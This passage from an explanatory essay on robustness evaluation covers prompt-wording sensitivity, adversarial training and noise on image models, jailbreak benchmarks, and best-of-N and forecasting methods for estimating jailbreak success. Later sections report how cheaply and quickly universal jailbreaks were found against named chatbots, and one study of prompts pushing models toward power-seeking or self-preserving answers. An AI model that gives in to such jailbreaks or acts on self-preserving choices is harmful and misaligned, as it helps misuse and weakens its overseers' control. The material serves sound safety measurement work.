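Nor is the worst score a maximal attack. The paraphrases came from a process that didn't look for the model's weaknesses, and an attacker could go on to try thousands more. Cao and colleagues treat 9.38 as a measure of the model's lower bound, but additional wordings can only push it down. It is therefore an upper limit on the score that a full search would leave. Their own figures for the same model show how strongly the result depends on the number of wordings:

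| Wordings per request | Worst score | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

For the same model, testing more wordings can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If each wording fails independently 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of *k* wordings fails is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one wording and 43% for 11. The same applies to repeated runs of a single prompt. *PrefPO* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if it works in all 20 runs, and notes that a prompt with 95% reliability passes only about 36% of the time.

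Random variation can therefore produce a gap even if the wording has no effect. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) gives an example in which researchers pick the best of 36 prompts rather than the worst. On a set of online comments, the chosen prompt raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 0.019, but picking the best of 36 equally good prompts would have produced a gain of 0.027 on average by chance. An auditor who reports the worst of 11 wordings should also run one wording 11 times and report the worst of those runs.

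An evaluator should always report how many prompt wordings were tested, and give the average score and the spread alongside the lowest score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured this spread for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts was typically 2% to 6% of its mean score, but on some tasks it reached 30% to 45%.

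### How much comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "Option 3" instead of "C", or "fifty years" instead of "50 years". They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both by fixed rules and with a language model as judge.

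On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under the rules and 0.5 points with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the rules could match equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. This is good evidence that poor answer matching caused many of the large swings in benchmark scores.

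It doesn't explain all prompt sensitivity, however. Cao and colleagues found sensitivity even with a language model as judge, although these judges also make errors, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how their scores depend on the wording of their instructions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, and the figure was only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

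For 27% of questions, the answer depends on the template. That matters a good deal to someone who asks a single question, though Hua and colleagues take the other 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter. Averages can stay stable despite such changes, because the questions a model starts getting wrong under a new wording may be balanced by others it starts getting right.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much variation on individual examples is hidden when templates are compared by their scores on a whole dataset. He compared the gap between the best and worst templates for the dataset with the average gap between the best and worst templates for each example. If template A gets only the first of two questions right and template B only the second, both score 50%, so the dataset gap is zero, but the average gap per example is 100 points. Across 11 datasets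 and four small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the whole-dataset comparison hid an average of 54% of the variation on individual examples. In both model families, this share was lower for the larger model.

An auditor of a language model therefore needs several wordings of each request and several answers to each wording. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) shows that repeated requests are practical with recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each of the 11 models tested received 30 separate requests for each of seven prompt versions in each dataset, for 9,240 responses in all. From such data, the auditor can report the average failure rate and the share of requests for which rewording changes the answer more often than repeating the same wording does.

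## Whether the worst case predicts ordinary failures

In two tests of the same model, the loan auditor found a harmful feasible change for 240 of the 1,000 applications and saw 70 fail under one random everyday slip. If either number predicted the other, she could skip one of the tests. The proven bounds are too loose to make that prediction, but the two failure rates might still be correlated in practice. For one simple kind of model, an exact formula links them.

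### The formula for a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear model, which separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary. Suppose an image lies on the correct side, at distance *d* from the boundary, and someone adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values. Movement parallel to the boundary never changes the answer, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The model fails when it exceeds *d*, so the failure rate μ is

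$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This is the same expression as the certified radius in randomised smoothing, with *p* = 1 − μ.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original picture. Each value adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so the noise has a typical length of σ√*n*, or 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the typical noise, which causes one only 1% of the time. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have a length of 0.17, and the attacker would have no such advantage.

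The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the direction of the change. Random noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, and only one leads straight to the boundary, so typically only about 0.1 of the noise's total length of 5.54 lies along it. An attacker can use the model's gradient to find that direction in one step and put the whole change into it. A search can therefore find the error easily, although a random change of length 0.23 would practically never reach it.

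The distance to the nearest error is not enough to tell how often such errors occur. When that distance is 0.23, the linear model fails on about 2 in a million noisy copies at σ = 0.05, on 1% at σ = 0.1 and on 12% at σ = 0.2. An auditor therefore also needs to know how strong the noise is in ordinary use. If the boundary isn't flat, she needs to know its shape too, because an attack may find an error in a tiny region that random noise almost never hits.

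Loan forms contain far fewer values than pictures. In the simple credit model that subtracts three times the debt from twice the income, an applicant with an income of 1.0 and debts of 0.4 is 0.22 from the decision boundary. If both fields contain random errors with σ = 0.1, the model wrongly rejects her 1.3% of the time. Those errors have a typical length of 0.14, so an attacker would need to make a change larger than the typical random error to get her rejected.

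### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The network with adversarial training deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted. Two images show the size of the deviations:

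| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet panda |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copies with a particular wrong label | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") |
| Typical length of the noise | 2.22 | 31.4 |
| Predicted distance to such an error | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance at which the attack found one | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The first error was about twice as far away as predicted, and the second about a quarter closer. But the first prediction, 0.081, doesn't match the reported failure rate of 0.21%. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%, so the paper may have a misplaced decimal point. The panda prediction covers only errors where the network labels the panda a poodle. When Ford and colleagues let the attack produce any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of 0.024, where the network mistook the panda for an indri, a kind of lemur.

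One part of the link, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Conversely, if an auditor proves that more than half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 have no error within 0.24, then the model misclassifies less than 1% of them. The inequality applies only to Gaussian noise, though, which has little in common with snow or a mistyped postcode.

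### What training against attacks does to other errors

If attacks and noise exploit the same weakness, a network trained to withstand attacks should also cope better with ordinary damage. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the kinds of image damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich had defined. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on random noise (σ = 0.1) |
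|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over all kinds tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training improved average accuracy, but at the highest severity it reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% at low contrast. The average would therefore mislead someone choosing a camera system for a foggy harbour. A plausible reason for the drop is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, and the network has learned to ignore small differences.

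On handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more resistant to small attacks but much more vulnerable to random noise. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each grey value black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

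Noise is still useful for exposing weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing a defence in noise is much quicker than designing an adaptive attack. Failing this test is a reason to suspect a defence, although the digit network shows that a defence can fail it and still work against small attacks.

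### The comparison in PRBench

For *PRBench*, a benchmark that covers more training methods, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 image models on seven datasets. They measured each model's accuracy under attack and its probabilistic robustness, meaning its robustness to random changes. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves both, while training on random changes barely improves accuracy under attack.

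The following results are for one network design on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues report noise scores only for images that the network classified correctly without noise. The last two columns convert these scores to shares of all images, assuming that the network still misclassifies the other images when noise is added.

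| Training | Unaltered images | Strongest attack | Noise up to 0.03, initially correct images | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The hybrid method trains on attacked images whose surroundings contain the largest region where every change causes an error.

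The table supports the claim that training on random noise doesn't stop attacks. A more elaborate method from Robey and colleagues, which gives extra weight to the most harmful of 20 random changes, seemed to do better because it kept 33% accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack. But two other attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

The claim that adversarial training also improves robustness to noise is weaker. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise, because they don't regard a consistently wrong answer as robust. That makes sense for measuring the harm done by noise, but users are also affected by the errors that were already there, which adversarial training raised from about 5% to 16%. Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network classifies 83.5% of all images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary one. An auditor who ranked these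 four networks by their resistance to attacks would put the two worst performers under weak noise at the top.

When the noise is four times as strong, adversarial training does much better than ordinary training for this network, but not for every network. For the largest one that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a pre-trained vision transformer, the same conversion under the stronger noise gives 86.7% with ordinary training and 85.6% with adversarial training.

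### New cameras, hospitals and data sources

Computer-generated noise is only a substitute for the changes that occur when models are in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on unaltered photographs. These included objects in varied scenes, frames from videos, and ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

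More accurate models usually do better on every test, which can make two kinds of robustness look related when they aren't. Suppose that one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the old photographs to 75% on the new ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost much more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

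$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}).$$

Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it was practically useless as a predictor. Effective robustness to artificial image damage was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.24. Among the ordinary models, accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

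Neighbouring video frames were an exception. They look almost the same to people, much like an image before and after a small attack. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it handled worst in a short sequence. Adversarially trained models beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But among networks of one common design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy on the worst frame by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. Results were better on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, where one adversarially trained model beat the prediction by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7.

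An experiment on medical images may help explain why training against attacks has such mixed effects. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered training images slightly so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. A specialist would see ordinary images with wrong labels, yet a second network trained on them reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. The second network must have learned from faint patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that tiny changes can reverse.

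Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on these patterns. In the same study, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and raised it on artificially damaged ones:

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

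A hospital could use these figures to decide which network to buy. If all errors are equally serious, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall when more than about 37% of tissue images, or 24% of retinal scans, are as badly damaged as the test images. On chest X-rays, it did no better on damaged images. Mouton and colleagues also recommend testing on images from independent sources, and the ImageNet results are a good reason not to assume that the gains would carry over.

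Newer models that connect images with text show a similar problem. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them, including versions of the widely used model CLIP trained to resist attacks. These versions often did worse than standard CLIP, correctly classifying only 34.2% of a set of difficult natural photographs and 31.6% of photographs of objects with a misleading word attached. These percentages don't measure accuracy in ordinary use, because the first set contains only photographs that an older network had got wrong, and misleading labels are rare. They are still evidence that resistance to tiny pixel changes doesn't guarantee resistance to other difficulties.

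### Language models

Testers can compare how a chatbot responds to plain harmful requests and to similar requests written as jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The consortium uses the same automated judge and grading scale for both conditions, so a change of judge can't explain a lower grade.

In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 29 of 39 systems dropped one grade under attack, six dropped two, and four kept their grade. Five of the six that dropped two grades fell from Good to Poor, so a system that starts at Good can end up with a lower grade than one that starts at Fair and stays there.

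*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a "substantial reshuffling" of safety rankings when testers added jailbreaks. Llama models had looked safe when asked directly, but jailbreaks succeeded against them several times as often as direct requests, and in some cases orders of magnitude more often. Claude models held up well, and jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often against them than direct requests.

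Neither comparison measures ordinary use, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with violent crime. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) come closer to the auditor's question in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, which compares accuracy on deliberately altered text with accuracy on product reviews and medical cases that they assumed were unlike the models' training data. The correlation was roughly zero for one Llama 2 model, negative for a larger one and positive for Mixtral. Each correlation is based on only a few scores, so its sign could easily change in a larger study, and the models are now old.

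### When rankings carry over

Model rankings carry over best between tests that use the same attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared language models on two collections of harmful requests and found rank correlations of about 0.96 or higher, with the same models ranked highest and lowest on both. Testers also have to score the answers the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the order of seven small models depended on how the testers measured success.

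A ranking of models from a worst-case test is most likely to hold in ordinary use when the ordinary changes resemble those in the attack, as sensor noise resembles small pixel changes, and the models are about equally accurate on unaltered inputs. The ranking is unreliable for new data sources and for large, simple changes such as fog. It can also fail when making one model resistant to attacks has greatly reduced its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

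That last case could easily arise in the invented loan audit. Suppose the lender is offered a hardened model that, out of 1,000 applications, gets 80 wrong as filed, 92 after a random slip and 150 under the worst feasible change the auditor can find. It makes 90 fewer wrong decisions than the current model on the worst-case test, and slips add only 12 wrong decisions instead of 20. But in ordinary business it would make 92 wrong decisions, compared with 70 for the current model.

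## Adding probability and effort to the worst case

The search in the hypothetical audit found a harmful feasible change for 240 of 1,000 loan applications, but it didn't measure how likely those changes are to occur by accident or how much effort it would take to find them deliberately. An application may fail under a tenth of all ordinary mistakes, or under only one in a billion. A dishonest applicant may succeed with the first lie he thinks of, or may need a copy of the model and a week of computing. An auditor can measure these differences, which account for much of the gap between "can fail" and "usually works".

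### Robustness to most changes

The intermediate measure from Robey and colleagues forgives each input a small share of harmful changes. Write π(*x*) for the share of random changes that make the model fail on input *x*, and ρ for the share that the auditor tolerates. The failure rate at that tolerance is

$$F(\rho)=\Pr_x\big[\pi(x)>\rho\big].$$

She estimates it by drawing many random changes for each input, running the model on every changed version, and counting the inputs for which more than a share ρ of the changes cause a failure.

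When ρ is zero, an input fails if any change with a real chance of occurring breaks the model, so *F*(0) is the worst-case failure rate for those changes. The typical failure rate is the area under the whole curve:

$$T=\int_0^1 F(\rho)\,d\rho.$$

In a second invented batch of 1,000 applications, 900 never fail, 60 fail for 1 in 1,000 random changes, 30 fail for 1 in 10, and 10 always fail. The worst-case rate is 10% and the typical rate is 1.3%. At a tolerance of 1%, the rate is 4%, which represents the 40 applicants who run a substantial risk from an ordinary slip.

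Checking a small tolerance takes many draws. If the auditor tries 100 changes on an input whose true failure share is 3%, she has a 19% chance of seeing at most one failure and wrongly passing the input at a tolerance of 1%.

Robey and colleagues also train models to meet a tolerance. They borrow a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases:

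1. Draw a batch of random changes for each training image and compute the model's error on each changed copy.
2. Find the cut-off that only a share ρ of these errors exceed.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the errors beyond the cut-off.
4. Repeat with new images and new changes.

With 20 changes per image and a tolerance of 10%, the training concentrates on the two most harmful changes. On CIFAR-10, with every colour value free to move by up to 8 steps out of 255, three training methods gave these results:

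| Training | Unaltered images | Under a gradient attack | Correct on at least 90% of random changes | Correct on at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| For most changes | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

The network trained for most changes is the best of the three against this kind of random noise, but it is useless against an attacker.

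A calculation for linear models explains how both can be true. Robey and colleagues consider two classes of normally distributed data and draw changes uniformly from a ball of radius ε. A model that has to withstand every change must allow for a shift of the full ε in the most harmful direction. If the model may fail on a share ρ of changes, it only has to allow for a smaller shift in that direction, one that random changes exceed with probability ρ. With 3,072 values per input, this shift is about 4% of ε when ρ is 1% and about 9% of ε when ρ is one in a million. Even a very small ρ therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also gives little protection against someone who can choose the direction.

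### Estimating very small failure shares

An auditor would need about 3 million draws for each input to confirm a tolerance of one in a million by plain sampling. Multilevel splitting, a standard statistical method, estimates such small probabilities in stages. Suppose a lender's model gives a deserving applicant a score well above the approval cut-off, and the auditor wants to know how often random slips would push the score below it.

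1. She draws 1,000 randomly altered versions of the application and records their scores.
2. She keeps the 100 versions with the lowest scores. The highest score among them is the first level, and about 10% of random versions fall below it.
3. She copies these 100 versions until she has 1,000 again, then alters each copy at random many times. She favours alterations that are common in ordinary use and refuses any that lift the score back above the level.
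4. She sets a new level at the lowest tenth of the new scores and repeats the process until many versions fall below the cut-off.

The failure share is the product of the shares at each stage. If she needs five levels and 30% of the final versions fail, the failure share is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. She has kept only 6,000 versions in all, although the repeated alterations in step 3 take extra runs.

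The method works only if scores worsen gradually on the way to a failure. If a faulty rule rejects everyone from one postcode, the neighbouring postcodes still score normally, so there is no path of worsening scores to follow. Splitting could then miss the failure, as an attack could, and return an estimate near zero even though the failure occurs regularly.

### Sampling where failures are common

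Automated vehicles pose a similar problem, because most driving is uneventful and a simulator that imitates it faithfully spends nearly all its time on empty roads. Importance sampling fills the simulation with dangerous situations and corrects for this afterwards. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The tester proceeds as follows:

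1. Choose a test distribution *q* in which trouble is common, with more rain, more sudden braking and more cars cutting in.
2. Draw *n* situations from *q* and run the vehicle's software in each.
3. Give every failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which is small if the test made the situation much more common than it is on the road.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of all runs:

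$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure in }x_i\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 targeted runs end in a failure, and each failing situation is 100,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic. Each failure then has a weight of 1 in 100,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives a real failure rate of one in a million. Without the weights, the vehicle would appear to fail 10% of the time.

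The 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 billion runs to be as precise. The gain shrinks when the weights are uneven. If one of the 1,000 failures had a weight of 1 in 100, that run would account for half the estimate, and another batch of runs without it would give a rate half as high.

To set the weights, the tester also needs to know how common each situation is. Suppose the vehicle fails when heavy rain (1 trip in 100), a dirty sensor (1 in 10) and a pedestrian stepping into the road (1 in 1,000) coincide. If these are independent, the failure rate is one in a million trips. If heavy rain always dirties the sensor, the rate is one in 100,000, ten times higher. Running more simulations doesn't correct for wrongly assuming independence, because every run uses the same wrong frequencies. A tester who knows the combined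 frequency only to within a factor of ten either way should report a range from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. The test distribution also has to include every kind of situation that can cause a failure, because the estimated failure rate leaves out failures in situations that are never tested.

A related method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. This gives engineers something to fix, but that sequence accounts for only part of the total failure rate, and identifying it requires the same frequencies.

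The loan auditor uses a simple form of importance sampling when she tests every kind of clerical slip equally often and then weights the results by how often each kind occurs. She can't weight the results for fraud this way, because a particular lie may become a thousand times more common than it was last year once a broker starts recommending it.

### Success after many attempts

For an attacker who can keep trying, an auditor can estimate the chance of success within a given number of attempts. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so it may comply with a request that it has already refused 39 times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this process. They assume that each harmful request has a fixed chance θ of succeeding per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that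 θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected attack success rate after *N* attempts per request is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α).

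With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance per attempt averages about 9% across requests. The table below compares the formula with a simpler case in which every request has that average chance.

| Attempts per request | Chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Every request has the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

Success grows more slowly with repeated attempts when the chance of success varies between requests, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. In this example, from about 100 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests still unsuccessful.

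Feng and colleagues use the formula to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. They make *n* attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most probable. They then start from the success rate measured after *n* attempts and extend it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}(N)=1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. Predictions for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

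The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 100 times, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The fitted curve allows for this. Its largest error was about 6 points, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

The parameter α controls how quickly an attack improves with repetition. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write in one passage that it grows rapidly. With β = 4, an attacker needs about 6,600 attempts per request to break 95% of the requests if α = 0.4, and more than 11 million if α = 0.2.

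Assuming that attempts are independent can make the predicted success rate too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, but an attacker will never reach attempt 1,000 if the company closes the account after ten suspicious messages. The beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter blocks some requests completely, the real curve levels off below 100%.

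Repeated attempts magnify the judge's errors too. If a judge mistakes 1 refusal in 1,000 for a harmful answer, a model that never gives harmful answers will seem to break on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. For one attack on Llama, the experiment's two judges put the success rate after 1,000 attempts at 97.55% and 87.99%. An auditor should have people read the answers counted as successful, particularly when only one appeared in many attempts.

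The formula doesn't apply to the loan model, which always gives the same answer to the same form. An applicant gains nothing by repeating a lie, so his chance of success depends on how many different lies he can try.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send it millions of different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of those prompts will be. They rely on the fact that a prompt which has never produced a harmful answer still has a measurable probability of producing one. For a specific harmful sentence, a developer can calculate this probability directly from the model's predictions for each token. For harmful answers in general, the developer has to sample many answers and count. The forecast then takes four steps:

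1. Measure the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The straight line means that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. It should shrink by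 another third, to about −2.7, at 10,000 prompts, and again to about −1.8 at 100,000, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 60.

A model can also be risky in use even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt.

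They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one harmful sentence. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This advantage matters because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

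Jones and colleagues also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when no prompt in the sample had pushed the model above a 50% chance of the bad answer, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method was therefore less accurate, and had a smaller advantage, in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

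The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of prompts, but checking this would be too expensive. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, as they did in these experiments. That assumption would fail for a new group of users or an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals. The line is fitted to ten points, so it depends heavily on which prompts were sampled.

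A direct search has different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A developer who uses both a forecast and a search can check whether prompts like those the search found come up in real use, and whether the forecast gives reason to expect failures the search missed.

### How much effort a failure takes

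Probability and effort are closely linked when an attacker works by trial and error. If every attempt costs *c* and has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the average cost of a first success is *c*/*p*. At 2 cents per attempt and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, that average is $20.

The average number of attempts can be a useless measure when some requests are much harder to break than others. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 18 attempts are enough to break half of the requests, but the average is infinite because a few requests take an almost unlimited number of attempts. An auditor should therefore report the number of attempts needed to break half of the requests, or 90% of them.

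For well-defended chatbots, testers often measure how long an expert takes to break the defenses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each one for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, here about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long. Both searches succeeded, and the resulting attacks worked about equally well, so final success rates alone would have shown almost no difference between the systems.

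The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to then, but the time needed depended heavily on the developer, the topic and whether the attacker could download the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The time experts need on one topic is therefore poor evidence of the time they would need on another.

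Expert time is also an unstable measure of effort, because software can replace it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attack that used to take a specialist a working day may now require mostly computing power.

FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak for cyberattack requests cost $24, and one that worked in every field tested cost $58. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably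 cost more than $14,000.

That $14,000 is a lower limit for one toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that it doesn't certify the models as secure. The figures assume an attacker who adds little effort of their own. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A model's developer can also search much harder. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in units of Nvidia's A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is more than 50 times the $14,000. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't express the improvement in hours or dollars, so a customer can't compare it with FAR.AI's prices.

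An alarming result can take little effort to produce. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, in one case with about 15 minutes' work.

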